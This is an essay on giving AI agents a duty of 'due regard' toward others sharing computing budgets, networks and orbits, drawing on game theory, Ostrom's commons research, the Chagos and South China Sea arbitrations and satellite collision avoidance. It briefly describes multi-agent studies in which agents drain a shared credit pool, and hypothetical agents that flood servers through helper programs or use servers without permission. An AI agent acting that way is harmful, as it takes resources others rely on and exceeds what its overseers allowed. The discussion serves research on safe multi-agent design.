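# Teaching AI agents due regard for others who share a resource

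## What sharing without coordination means, and where due regard fits

Due regard is a duty in international law. A party that exercises a freedom, such as the freedom to sail the high seas or to put a satellite into orbit, must take into account the rights or interests of others there, as far as the circumstances require. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks for a person or an organisation, now raise a similar problem. They use computing budgets, network links, radio channels and markets that other people's agents also need, often with no way of settling who gets what. Teaching them due regard means building them to limit their own use for the sake of the others, even when nobody has assigned them a share.

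*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulates one such case. Four researchers each give an agent a queue of jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget. The 92 jobs need 288 million output tokens (the fragments of text that a language model produces), but the budget allows only 100 million. Each agent is initially given only its own user's request, and in one version of the experiment the agents cannot message one another. If all four start every job on their lists, the budget covers about a third of the work, which may not include the most important jobs.

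### Shared resources and social dilemmas

The overnight budget is a *shared resource*, meaning that several independent parties draw on it and one party's use reduces the quantity or quality of what is left for the rest. The definition includes quality because some resources never run out. For example, a transmission doesn't use up a radio channel, but two transmitters using it at the same moment can garble each other's signals.

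In *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom used a narrower category, the common-pool resource, defined by two properties: what one user takes is gone for the others, and keeping users out is difficult. Fisheries and groundwater are her standard examples. A computing budget fits less well, since a laboratory can revoke an access key. This matters for the choice of remedy, because charging for a resource works only where somebody can turn away those who do not pay.

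An *external cost* is a loss that an agent's action causes to others and that does not show up in the agent's own results. Large enough external costs produce a *social dilemma*, in which each party does better for itself by taking more, but all of them would do better if all took less. A well-known example is Garrett Hardin's 1968 pasture, open to every herder, where each gains by adding another animal until the grass is gone. Such a process settles at what game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone, even though the state may not be good for anyone.

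In a small invented example, three agents share one machine, and each decides how many jobs to run on it. Jobs slow each other down, so each job is worth 12 points minus the total number of jobs running. Each agent's score is the total value of its own jobs.

| Jobs the agent runs | Its score if the other two run two each | Its score if the other two run three each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 |
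| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |

Suppose all three agents start with two jobs each. Six jobs run, each worth 6 points, so every agent scores 12. If one agent adds a third job, the value of every job on the machine drops to 5. That agent now scores 15, a gain of 3, while the other two fall from 12 to 10 each. The external cost is 4 points, more than the gain, and none of it appears in the score of the agent that caused it. The other two can also raise their own scores by adding a job. Once they both have, nine jobs run at 3 points each and everyone scores 9. An agent that then switches to two or four jobs scores only 8, so three jobs each is a Nash equilibrium, even though all three users are worse off than when each agent ran two.

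People in laboratories do no better at first. Ostrom and her colleagues gave each of eight subjects tokens to divide between a safe investment and a common pool whose return depended on what everybody put in. The Nash equilibrium was for each subject to put 8 tokens in the pool, 64 in total, but they would have earned considerably more at a total of 36. Over repeated rounds without communication, they put in more than 64, doing slightly worse than the prediction for self-interested players. Overuse fell when the experimenters let them talk face to face, even though their promises weren't binding.

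Lack of coordination can also cause waste when nobody is greedy. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine language model agents each chose between two services of limited capacity, A and B. They received identical prompts and could not see one another's choices. Completing eight jobs required some agents to choose A and others B. The agents didn't know the services' capacities or how many agents there were. If they had, in equilibrium each would have picked A with probability 0.81, and together they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. Shared evidence that A was usable raised the rate at which agents chose A by 68.5 percentage points in one model and 75.0 in another, and when all nine chose A, they completed fewer than 7.29 jobs. This problem differs from that of the three-agent machine, because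 consideration for others gives each agent a reason to use less but doesn't determine which of nine identical agents should go elsewhere.

### Three remedies and where they run out

The usual first answer is a central allocator, someone with authority over the machine who ends the dilemma by giving each agent two jobs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, discusses a case close to the overnight budget, in which a team of agents drains a pool of credit well before its daily refill because no single agent has an incentive to conserve. The report's controls include quotas, rationing and automatic throttling when total use passes a threshold. All of these depend on a body that can impose them on every user.

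People who share a resource can reach explicit agreement without a ruler. Ostrom's group screened more than 500 case studies of resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems, and found many in which the users had organised themselves. In every self-organised system, the users had rules about who could take part and how to divide the yield, monitored each other, and punished breaches locally. For AI agents, the counterparts would be shared communication protocols and commitment devices, which make an agent's promises enforceable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes both, and points out that a communication protocol is useful only if both parties can use it.

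The third answer is to use prices or property rights. If the owner of the machine charges 4 points per job, a third job that adds 3 points to an agent's score is no longer worth running, and two jobs each becomes the equilibrium. Agents can stay selfish, because the charge makes each one pay for the harm its jobs do to the others. Tradable rights to run a job would work similarly. But somebody has to know that the right charge is about 4, collect it, and shut out agents that do not pay.

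Each of these can be missing, and in some settings all of them are. There may be no channel between the parties, or no time to use one, as when two senders start transmitting within the same fraction of a second. The parties may have no common authority, and may not know who the others are or how many there are. Reid and colleagues put such settings in a separate category, "open environments", where long-running agents meet on public infrastructure that no central body governs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* that most methods for training agents to work together rely on coordination worked out in advance, which is impractical when different organisations build and deploy the agents independently. Ostrom's field evidence is also discouraging, because the model of selfish, rational users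 predicted the overall outcome rather well where users did not know one another and could not communicate effectively.

### Due regard as a fourth remedy

The remaining option is for each party to limit itself. An agent with due regard estimates how its own use affects others and holds back as far as the situation warrants, without waiting for an instruction, a price or a deal. On the three-agent machine, it would weigh what each further job adds for its user against what it takes from the others. If the other two agents run two jobs each, each of its first three jobs takes 4 points from them. The first adds 7 points for its user, the second 5 and the third 3, so it stops at two. To do this, it needs some idea of who else is on the machine and what they lose, which is less than an agreement needs.

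Reid and colleagues object that voluntary restraint does not work because, over repeated dealings, an organisation that configures its agents to respect a shared resource loses out to others that take more. The example supports them on the direction of the effect. If one agent stays at two jobs while the others run three, it scores 8 and they score 12 each, so its restraint loses its own user 1 point and gains the other two users 3 points each. Training cannot remove this weakness. Reid and colleagues recommend enforcement through a shared governance framework, but an open environment lacks one. The objection is also weaker when the same disposition is widespread. If all three agents run on a model whose developer trained it to stop at two, every user gets 12. Only experiments can settle how much restraint survives among rivals that lack this disposition.

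Due regard has a history in law because seafaring and spacefaring states have long been in this position, with wide freedoms and no sovereign above them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 uses the phrase without defining it, according to *Due Regard*, a lexicon entry from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The space lawyer Andrea Harrington says in Brookings' *'Due Regard' and the Evolving Law of Outer Space Operations* that states have neglected the principle in space and applied it inconsistently.

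Due regard is vague partly because it is, in legal terms, a *standard* and not a *rule*. A rule draws a fixed line, such as "no agent may run more than two jobs". A standard asks for a judgement in context, such as "run no more than is reasonable given what the others need". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is settled. A rule's content is settled before anyone acts, while a judge settles a standard's content afterwards, when looking at what somebody did. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, because every actor has to work out what they require and every adjudicator has to do so again.

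This seems to favour rules for software, which may face the same choice thousands of times a night, so that the effort of drafting a rule is spread over many uses. But a rule can fit the circumstances badly. On a night when the other two agents are idle, the two-job limit holds the remaining agent to 20 points, when six jobs would have earned 36 and harmed nobody. A better rule would divide six jobs by the number of agents present. It is more complicated but still a rule, because its content is fixed in advance; Kaplow insists on separating how complex a rule is from when its content is decided. But it requires the agent to count the others, and it treats urgent and trivial jobs alike. To fix each such problem, whoever drafts the rule has to foresee a circumstance that the standard leaves to judgement.

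Due regard is easily confused with three other things one might want from an agent, the first of which is altruism. Suppose the other two agents run three jobs each, and the third values everyone's points equally. The total is then highest if the third agent runs nothing, which gives the others 18 points each and its own user zero. Due regard does not require this. An agent that owes due regard keeps its own freedom to use the resource, and does not have to leave because the others are greedy.

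Due regard also differs from obedience to a user. A user wants the jobs done, and a perfectly obedient agent will run the third job unless the user mentions the neighbours. Paliskara and colleagues stress that agents can act reasonably for their own users and still produce a poor result for the group. An agent owes due regard to people who gave it no instructions and may not know it exists, so due regard can require it to do somewhat less for its user than it could.

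Due regard also doesn't ban all harm. Once one agent is using the machine, every job that another agent adds lowers the first one's score, so a strict ban would leave the whole machine to whoever arrived first. A strict reading does have some support, since UNIDIR reports that the law of the sea includes a duty to refrain from acts that might adversely affect others' use. But an arbitral tribunal in 2015 took the looser view that the regard owed varies with the case, and only that view allows several parties to use a crowded resource.

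The steps for giving agents such a duty have a natural order. The first is to establish what the duty requires, on which courts and states have the longest record. The second is to write it down in terms a machine can apply. The third is to decide whose interests count, which is awkward in a market because almost every sale hurts a rival. Only then does it make sense to train agents to comply. Tests have to put many agents on one resource together, because an agent that looks considerate alone may behave differently in a crowd. Finally, an investigator audits the records to work out what an agent knew about the others and what it did with that knowledge.

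## What courts have required of states at sea

Courts and tribunals have worked out what due regard requires mainly in disputes about the sea. States concluded the governing treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in 1982, and it took effect in 1994. Kim and Moh (2025), in *Due Regard Obligations in Areas beyond National Jurisdiction*, count 18 provisions of the Convention that impose the duty, but the Convention has no authoritative definition of it.

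Two of these provisions apply in the *exclusive economic zone*, a belt of sea that can reach 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state has sovereign rights over the zone's fish, oil and other resources, while all other states may sail through it, fly over it and lay cables in it. Article 56(2) requires the coastal state to have due regard to the rights and duties of other states. Article 58(3) requires other states to have due regard to the coastal state's rights and duties, and to follow its lawful regulations, such as fishing quotas. On the high seas beyond the zone, no state has a special claim, and Article 87(2) requires each state to have due regard to the interests of others exercising the freedom of the high seas.

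A shared computing budget is more like the high seas than the exclusive economic zone, because all its users have the same standing. But the leading cases come from waters near a coast, where one side has rights that the other lacks, so applying them to equals requires a further argument. Even there, as Gaunce (2016) points out in *The South China Sea Award and the duty of "due regard"*, lawyers disagree about whether Articles 56(2) and 58(3) impose equally strong duties on both sides.

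### From "reasonable regard" to "due regard"

The duty is older than the Convention. The High Seas Convention of 1958 already required states to exercise their freedoms "with reasonable regard to the interests of other States". The International Court of Justice applied this principle in 1974, in a dispute over fishing grounds around Iceland. Iceland had extended its exclusive fishing zone from 12 to 50 nautical miles in 1972, which would have shut out British trawlers that had fished there for decades. According to the summary of the ICJ's *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1974), the judges ruled by ten votes to four that Iceland could not, on its own authority, exclude British vessels from the waters between the two limits or restrict their activities there. They also held that both countries had to negotiate in good faith.

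The Court accepted that Iceland deserved a preferential share because its people depended on the fishery, and that Britain had established rights there. It left the two governments to agree on a division rather than simply siding with the earlier user.

The later change from "reasonable regard" to "due regard" means little, and Kim and Moh treat the two phrases as equivalent. "Due regard" entered the 1982 text, they say, as a translation of the Spanish *debida consideración*, while "reasonable regard" remains in an article on seabed mining because the United States had proposed that wording.

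### The Chagos arbitration

The most detailed account of the duty comes from a dispute over the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean. The United Kingdom governed the islands as a dependency of Mauritius, its colony, until 1965, when it detached them. To win the consent of Mauritian political leaders, it made several promises, known as the Lancaster House undertakings. It promised that Mauritians would keep fishing rights in the surrounding waters and receive the benefit of any oil or minerals found there, and that it would return the islands once it no longer needed them for defence. Mauritius became independent in 1968.

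On 1 April 2010 the United Kingdom declared a marine protected area around the archipelago. It covered the entire 200-mile zone and banned all fishing, according to Mauritius' *Notification under Article 287 and Annex VII, Article 1 of UNCLOS* (2010), which opened the case. Mauritian vessels could fish there until then.

The British government had raised the plan with Mauritius beforehand in bilateral talks, but *The Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration* (2016), a law journal article, describes that discussion as limited. The United States has a military base on the largest island, and the tribunal noted that British officials had weighed American interests, suggested compromises and offered assurances, but had done none of this with Mauritius.

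The five arbitrators first had to decide how much of the case they could hear. Mauritius argued that the United Kingdom was not the coastal state and so had no power to declare the area. By three votes to two, the tribunal declined to rule on this because it was really a dispute about who owned the islands. It unanimously agreed to decide whether the declaration was compatible with British duties under the Convention.

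In its March 2015 award, the tribunal held that Article 56(2) required the United Kingdom to give Mauritius's rights whatever regard was "called for by the circumstances and by the nature of those rights". It declined to find "any universal rule of conduct" in the phrase "due regard". The United Kingdom had no "uniform obligation to avoid any impairment" of Mauritius's rights, but it also could not proceed "as it wishes, merely noting such rights".

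The tribunal listed what the extent of the regard depends on instead of setting a rule. These *Chagos factors* are the nature and importance of the other state's rights, how far the planned activity would impair them, the nature and importance of that activity, and whether alternative approaches are available.

The tribunal found that the ban had in effect extinguished Mauritius's fishing rights in the territorial sea, the band of water closest to the islands. The promise to return the archipelago also gave Mauritius an interest in any major decision affecting the islands' future use. The tribunal considered these rights significant and held that they deserved a corresponding degree of regard. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, summarised the outcome in *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration (Mauritius v. United Kingdom)* (2015), reporting that the undertakings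 were legally binding and that the United Kingdom had breached the Convention.

The tribunal found the United Kingdom in breach because it hadn't properly consulted a state whose rights it was about to impair. The tribunal did not judge whether the protected area was a good conservation measure, or decide how large an area the United Kingdom could have declared after proper talks.

### The South China Sea ruling

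A year later another tribunal applied the duty to a state's control over vessels it did not operate. The Philippines had complained that China let Chinese vessels fish at Mischief Reef and Second Thomas Shoal, two reefs in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. China took no part in the proceedings and did not accept that the Philippines had rights there.

In *The South China Sea Arbitration* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2016), the tribunal started from the Chagos passage and asked how much regard Article 58(3) required for fishing. It adopted the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's conclusion, from a 2015 advisory opinion, that a state must take all necessary measures to keep vessels flying its flag from fishing illegally. The state doesn't have to guarantee that no vessel will ever break the rules, but to show due regard it must exercise at least *due diligence*, meaning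 a serious effort to prevent illegal fishing.

The tribunal had little evidence, only reports from May 2013 by Philippine armed forces observers who had watched from a distance. It accepted the reports because China claimed jurisdiction over fishing in the area and had issued permits to its fishermen, and because Chinese fleets had behaved in the same way at other reefs. It thought the fishing had probably continued after May 2013 but made no finding about the later period, for which it had no direct evidence.

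The tribunal decided the matter on the basis of China's knowledge and control. Government surveillance ships had closely escorted the fishing vessels in every reported instance, so the officers on board knew what the fishermen were doing and could have stopped them. The tribunal contrasted this with the more usual case, in which vessels fish covertly far from any official presence and it may be hard to establish what a government could realistically have done.

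According to Gaunce, this was the first decision to find a state in breach of Article 58(3). Gaunce also observes that the tribunal did not go through the Chagos factors one by one. It did not compare the importance of each side's activities or look for alternatives. Gaunce suggests that such balancing suits an activity that is lawful in itself, such as declaring a protected area, and matters less when the activity is unlawful from the start.

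Both points apply to AI agents. An agent controls the helper programs it starts much as a government controls its escorts, so it can't show due regard while those helpers flood a server that others need. An agent without permission to use a server can't justify using it by showing that its task was important.

### Consulting, balancing and taking care

Lawyers divide the duty in these cases into two parts, or limbs. The *procedural limb* requires a state to consult those whose rights or interests its plans may affect. Kim and Moh read the Chagos award to mean that the consultation must be timely, supply the relevant information and include suggestions for compromise. The *substantive limb* requires the state to balance its own use against the rights and interests of the others and look for an arrangement that accommodates both.

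A state can fail either requirement. The United Kingdom failed mainly on procedure. A state could also hold long and courteous talks and then go ahead with its original plan without weighing anything it had heard, which would satisfy the procedural requirement at most. On the three-agent machine described earlier, asking the other agents what they plan to run is consultation, and stopping at two jobs is the result of balancing.

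Due regard is also an *obligation of conduct*, which means that a state is judged by the care it took and not by whether it avoided harm. This leaves states some freedom to choose their own measures. It also protects a careful party from blame for bad luck. For example, an agent that checked the load on a machine, estimated the effect of its jobs and held some back has not breached the duty merely because another user's job then failed for lack of memory. An agent that never checked should count as careless even if the machine happened to be empty, although no tribunal has had to rule on a case in which no harm occurred.

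A software agent can meet a duty to take care even when it can't control the outcome. But care is harder for its builders to measure than harm, because it depends on what information the agent had, what else it could have found out and what it did with the information.

### Earlier users and future users

Textbooks differ on whether an established use of the high seas takes priority over a new one that conflicts with it. Kim and Moh cite Churchill, Lowe and Sander for the view that it does, and Tullio Treves for the view that only the priorities written into the Convention count.

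The Convention sets some priorities explicitly. When states lay submarine cables or pipelines, Article 79(5) requires them to have due regard to those "already in position", and in particular not to make them harder to repair. Installations for seabed mining may not interfere with recognised sea lanes essential to international navigation, or be set up in areas of intense fishing. These provisions seem to be stronger evidence against a general priority for established use than for one, because drafters who believed that earlier users always came first would have had little reason to protect cables and sea lanes separately. Kim and Moh likewise find no general priority in the Convention, although those who favour established use can treat the provisions as examples of one.

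Long use can still create rights in other ways. In the South China Sea case, the Philippines complained that Chinese vessels had kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. It relied on the jurist Gerald Fitzmaurice, who had argued that a country whose vessels have long fished an area acquires a "vested interest" in continuing. The tribunal upheld the fishermen's claim, but under the law on traditional fishing in territorial waters rather than the duty of due regard.

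The Chagos factors do not include seniority, though it can matter indirectly. Someone who has built a livelihood or laid a cable usually loses more from an interruption than someone who has yet to start. A computing job that has run for nine hours and would have to restart deserves more regard than one still waiting in a queue, because stopping it would be a greater impairment. But arriving first does not give its owner a permanent claim to the machine.

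According to Kim and Moh, the duty of due regard arises only where there is an actual prospective conflict of rights or interests. A coastal state that is doing nothing in part of its zone can't invoke due regard to turn away one cable-layer after another. Similarly, where the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-seabed mining, has only reserved an area for future contracts, other users do not yet owe anyone due regard there, though they would be wise to follow developments. On this reading, an agent that is the only user of a machine may run as many jobs as it likes.

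In the Chagos award, the tribunal counted Mauritius's interest in what would happen to the islands before the United Kingdom returned them, even though nobody knew when that would be. A future interest can evidently matter if somebody already holds a definite claim to it. An agent that uses up a budget overnight when another team has booked it for the morning would be in a position comparable to the United Kingdom's.

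A party also can't tell whether its plans conflict with anyone else's without looking. Kim and Moh's first step for a state that wants to collect marine organisms on the high seas is to map all the ongoing activities in the area. So even if the duty to hold back depends on a conflict, some duty to look for one has to come earlier. An agent would need to check for conflicts before it starts using the resource.

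### When consultation is impossible

The procedural part of the duty looks like a serious obstacle for agents that share a resource but have no way to communicate. Kim and Moh argue that a state cannot discharge the duty by deciding alone, because balancing inherently involves two or more parties, who need to negotiate and suggest compromises. Taken literally, this would mean that an agent unable to reach the others must either stay off the resource or breach the duty whenever it uses it.

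The cases do not always require consultation. The Chagos tribunal wrote that assessing how much regard is due would necessarily involve some consultation "in the majority of cases", which implies that in a minority it need not. The South China Sea tribunal found a breach without asking whether China had consulted anyone. It required China to control its own fleet, which a state can do without a reply from its neighbour. Even Kim and Moh relax the requirement for activities that do not compete with each other. For these, notice may be enough, since a worried state can then ask for talks or take its own measures.

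No court has decided what a party owes when it has no means of consulting. Since the duty is one of conduct, the sensible answer is that the party must still meet the rest of it by finding out what it can about who is there, estimating the harm, looking for alternatives and restraining whatever it controls. It should probably also leave others a wider margin than it would after consulting them, because its estimate of what they need may be wrong and nobody can correct it. The United Kingdom's conduct does not justify silence here, since it had a channel to Mauritius and barely used it.

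Developers can often reach the people who share a resource with their agents, even when the agents cannot. Before releasing an agent that will run on a public service, a developer can ask the operator and other users what kinds of load cause them trouble, and design the agent accordingly. This is a limited form of consultation, because the agent still can't learn from it what a specific user needs at a given time.

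### New actors on the high seas

A new treaty came into force in January 2026 to protect biodiversity in the high seas and the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction. States had adopted it in June 2023 as an agreement under the Convention. It applies due regard to several new situations, including the collection of organisms for their genetic material, known as *marine genetic resources*.

States that plan such collection must notify a central information platform. Kim and Moh think this is necessary, but that the collecting state should also contact those whose activities its work could disturb. It may not know who they all are, because the treaty requires due regard for the rights and legitimate interests of coastal states without defining which states count as coastal here. Negotiators dropped a narrower draft that covered only states whose own waters contain the same resources. For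 agents, the equivalent of the platform would be a public log of planned use. Posting to the log helps, but an agent should still directly message any user it knows it will affect.

In a larger departure, the treaty also places the duty on an institution. Its Conference of the Parties, the assembly of member states, can create protected areas on the high seas and must have due regard to the rights and duties of all states when it does so. Kim and Moh call this unprecedented. A state balances its own rights against those of others, but the Conference has only powers under the treaty, not rights of its own. If it wants to ban fishing in waters where a regional fisheries body has given a country a quota, for example, it has to weigh that quota even though it does not compete for the fish.

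How much effort the Conference owes is unsettled. Inviting states and other bodies to comment may be enough, or the Conference may have to meet the same standard as a state and investigate conflicts it becomes aware of, even if nobody has reported them. A designer would face the same choice with a single agent that allocates a resource among many users, some of whom never respond to its messages.

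Companies such as mining contractors and cable-laying firms work on the high seas, but the duty for their activities falls on states, such as the state that sponsors a contractor or the one whose flag a cable ship flies. The law can thus require care in what a firm does while holding someone else responsible for it. This is a closer model for AI agents than the Conference is, because an agent can do the balancing while its developer or operator is responsible for the result.

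### Whether the standard is too vague

In *Due regard obligations in the law of the sea convention*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Fasia (2024) partly accepts the objection that a standard that depends on the circumstances does not tell anyone what to do. Fasia acknowledges that the indeterminate wording can make the duty hard to apply, and that the lack of clarity harms both individual states and shared interests. The factors have no weights, and the Chagos passage does not explain how to compare a small loss of an important right with a large loss of a minor one.

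Vagueness also lets tribunals consider unexpected matters. *The Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration* argues that the balancing exercise gave a tribunal with jurisdiction only over the law of the sea an indirect way to rule on a colonial-era promise to return territory. Few people would have predicted this in 1982. A party trying to comply can't easily prepare for considerations nobody has listed in advance.

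The reply is that the duty is supposed to depend on context. Fasia calls due regard "interstitial", meaning that it has no independent content and operates in the gaps between other rights, helping them to function together. Some of the Convention's provisions call for open-ended balancing with a test of reasonableness, while others require a state to consider specified factors and act within defined limits. A drafter who finds open-ended balancing too loose can therefore add such factors and limits while keeping the due regard standard.

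The two rejected readings in the Chagos case support this reply, because neither fixed rule gives an acceptable answer in every case. A ban on any impairment would have given Mauritius a veto over every conservation measure that affected its fishing, however minor, while a duty merely to take note would have let the United Kingdom do what it did.

In both cases the conduct was easy to condemn. One government had hardly consulted a state whose rights it was extinguishing, and the other had sent ships to protect illegal fishing. The cases offer much less help in judging a careful party that consulted, estimated the harm reasonably and took slightly too much, which is the position a well-built agent would usually be in. The tribunals did not say how much weight to give each factor, so a designer has to decide that, and can begin by turning each factor into a question.

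| Chagos factor | Question for the agent's designer |
|---|---|
| Nature of the others' rights | Do the other users have a reserved share or a promise, or only the same open access as the agent? |
| Importance of those rights | How will the agent tell another user's urgent work from work that can wait? |
| Extent of the anticipated impairment | How will the agent estimate, before it starts, how far its use will slow, shrink or block what others are doing? |
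| Nature and importance of the agent's own activity | What does its user lose if the agent takes less or waits, and what stops the agent from exaggerating that loss? |
| Availability of alternative approaches | Which other times, places or smaller amounts must the agent consider before it goes ahead? |

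## Due regard in orbit: the treaty and what satellite operators do

Satellite operators share low orbits much as AI agents might share a computing budget. No operator owns an altitude or has authority over the rest, and software now makes many of the decisions that keep satellites apart. All states have equal standing in space, unlike the parties to the leading cases on due regard at sea.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to conduct all their activities in space "with due regard to the corresponding interests of all other States Parties". UNIDIR notes that this duty limits the freedom to explore and use space that Article I guarantees.

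Interests are broader than rights. Every operator has an interest in not burning fuel to dodge its neighbours, even though none has a right to an empty orbit. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session*, a transcript of a 2025 meeting, includes a symposium on the clause at which Sergio Marchisio, who chairs the European Centre for Space Law, explained that the drafters of Article IX had deliberately moved from strictly defined rights to broader interests. On this reading, the duty covers legitimate interests even where no treaty has made them legal rights.

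Article IX also requires a state to consult the others before starting an activity if it has reason to believe that the activity would cause "potentially harmful interference" with their peaceful use of space. *Harmful interference* means disturbance serious enough to obstruct another party's lawful use. A state that fears such interference from another state's plans may ask for consultation, but neither side has to reach an agreement.

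*The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities* (Listner, 2022) traces these provisions to a single experiment, Project West Ford. The US Air Force released copper needles into orbit in 1961 and 1963 to reflect radio signals. Astronomers feared for their observations and the Soviet Union protested, so the United States agreed to consult before similar experiments. The second release turned out not to harm astronomy. Consultation suits a rare experiment that a government plans months ahead much better than it suits modern orbital traffic, where operators may have only hours to settle which of two satellites moves.

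### A clause that no state has invoked

Kai-Uwe Schrogl, a former chair of the UN's legal subcommittee on space, writes in *"Due Regard" in Outer Space* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) that no country has formally invoked the due regard clause in almost 60 years, and none has used the right to request consultation. He finds this remarkable because states often jam each other's satellites and have tested anti-satellite weapons. He wants states to start invoking the clause and suggests asking the International Court of Justice, which has never dealt with space law, for an advisory opinion on what the clause means.

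States came closest to a formal request for consultation in January 2007, when China tested an anti-satellite missile. Japan asked China to confirm the test afterwards, but Listner points out that a request for consultation has to come before the activity. Western intelligence services probably knew about the plan in advance, but their governments didn't request consultation either. Listner's explanation is that a request would have revealed what those services knew and set a precedent that rivals could later use to pry into Western military satellites.

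A sceptic can build a strong case from this that the clause is empty. The treaty doesn't define due regard, no court has applied the clause, and no state has complained of a breach. Listner adds that the word "potentially" makes the duty to consult a "hair trigger". Read literally, the duty would cover nearly every launch, because nobody can be certain that a satellite will never interfere with another. In practice, governments treat consultation as a policy choice. Listner suggests asking what a reasonably prudent state would do in the same activity, but concedes that rival powers will disagree about what is reasonable. Even Setsuko Aoki, a law professor who defended the principle at the United Nations symposium, said it was hard to tell whether a state has observed or breached the duty.

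The clause has never settled a dispute, as the sceptic points out, but the duty may still have content, since states can follow a duty without citing it. Andrea Harrington, also speaking at the United Nations symposium, drew on the Chagos award to argue that due regard means the regard that is reasonable under the circumstances. The duty allows some interference and prohibits only "unjustified disregard". Harrington considers this no vaguer than the rule underlying all treaty law, that states must perform their treaties in good faith.

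Harrington also called due regard "optimal regard", a standard that allows the greatest overall use of space by all parties. This goes further than reasonableness and is more open to dispute. If "overall use" means total use, a fleet that serves millions of customers could always outweigh a small country's only satellite. Speakers on Latin American and African perspectives stressed that the treaty also requires the use of space to benefit all countries, whatever their level of development, which makes it hard to read "optimal" as a simple total.

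Other speakers described ways to specify what the duty requires without waiting for a court. Japan has done so through licences. An operator whose satellite can change orbit must show that it has an organisation for assessing risk, a procedure for notifying anyone its operations might harm, and the technical ability to avoid a collision. Companies that service other satellites in orbit must meet 17 requirements, including publishing enough about a mission for affected states to request consultation. Aoki said that Japan acted alone because an international standard was hard to agree on, and acknowledged that one state's practice may not achieve much.

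Antonino Salmeri, who directs the Lunar Policy Platform, divided the duty into stages. A state considers others' interests while it plans, takes care while it operates, and consults in good faith if somebody asks. All of this depends on information, because a state cannot consider interests it does not know about. An official from the European Space Agency's operations centre added that, day to day, operators still coordinate case by case and trust each other to share data and be ready to act.

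### The space station complaint of 2021

One dispute shows what happens when that trust is missing. In December 2021 China told the UN that its crewed space station had twice moved to avoid satellites in Starlink, the US company SpaceX's internet constellation. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) quotes the complaint. One satellite had descended from about 555 km to 382 km by late June 2021, and the station moved out of its way on 1 July. On 21 October another Starlink satellite was manoeuvring continuously. China didn't know its plan and couldn't judge how far it might stray from its predicted path, so the station moved again.

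SpaceNews reported that China filed its notification under Article V of the treaty, which concerns dangers to astronauts. Listner reads this as a way for China to complain about interference without invoking Article IX and setting a precedent for consultation.

In *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* (2022), the US Mission to the UN in Vienna replied that US Space Command had not estimated a significant probability of collision in either case and had sent no warning because neither encounter reached its emergency threshold. The mission added that the United States knew of no attempt by China to make contact beforehand. China's foreign ministry said that it had emailed several times and received no reply. According to Zhao (2022), *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses*, the ministry also rejected the American threshold, arguing that the United States had no standing to set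 one unilaterally.

The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell checked public orbital data and found that both passes would have come within about a kilometre if the station hadn't moved. The Space Review compares this with the box NASA draws around the International Space Station. The box is 4 km deep and 50 km on each side, and NASA studies any object predicted to enter it more closely. The October pass would have been well inside such a box. But a kilometre can be safe when both orbits are known precisely, so the American claim of a low probability may also have been correct. Neither government published its calculated distances.

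More worryingly, the Starlink satellite seems from McDowell's data to have made a small avoidance manoeuvre in July at around the same time as the station, apparently without any communication between the operators. Two parties trying to avoid a collision can cause one if they don't coordinate their moves.

The dispute was hard to settle because the two sides shared neither a definition of danger nor a rule about who should move. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told Breaking Defense (2022) that even US operators had no national threshold for manoeuvring and no rule for encounters between two active satellites. Both sides can be faulted for how much care they took. The October data show no avoidance manoeuvre by the Starlink satellite, and China waited five months after the July encounter before complaining to the UN. In February 2022 China began publishing the station's orbital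 data every day, a small but useful result of the dispute.

### How a satellite decides to move

A *conjunction* is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. To find one, an operator or tracking service needs an *ephemeris* for each object, which is a table of its expected positions over the coming days that accounts for any planned manoeuvres. Software compares the tables, and when two objects are predicted to pass too close to each other, it issues a *conjunction data message* giving the time, the predicted distance and the uncertainty in both positions.

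The next step is to turn this into a probability. The objects usually pass each other at several kilometres per second, so over the short encounter their paths are nearly straight. Analysts can then ignore the direction of travel and ask how far apart the objects will be in the plane at right angles to it. In the simplest case, where the uncertainty is the same in every direction across that plane, the collision probability is approximately

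P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance, and σ measures the uncertainty in their relative position. The first factor compares the size of the objects with the area where they might be. The second shrinks quickly as d grows relative to σ.

In an invented example, two satellites have a combined radius of 5 metres and a predicted miss distance of 300 metres. Only the quality of the data changes from row to row.

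| Position uncertainty (σ) | Collision probability | Response if the satellite moves above 0.3 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Less than 0.0001 in a million | Stays |
| 100 m | 14 in a million | Moves |
| 1,000 m | 12 in a million | Moves |
| 10,000 m | 0.1 in a million | Stays |

Halving the uncertainty from 100 to 50 metres makes the manoeuvre unnecessary, even though the satellites and their predicted paths are the same. In the last row, the probability is low only because the satellites could be almost anywhere within many kilometres, so a low probability can result from poor information. An automated system that relied on probability alone would become less careful as its information got worse.

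An automated system receives the message, calculates the probability and plans a manoeuvre if it exceeds a threshold. KeepTrack says Starlink satellites do this on board, without a person in the loop, and considers this the only practical way to run a fleet of more than 10,000. SpaceX told US regulators in 2021 that people still had an oversight role, according to The Space Review.

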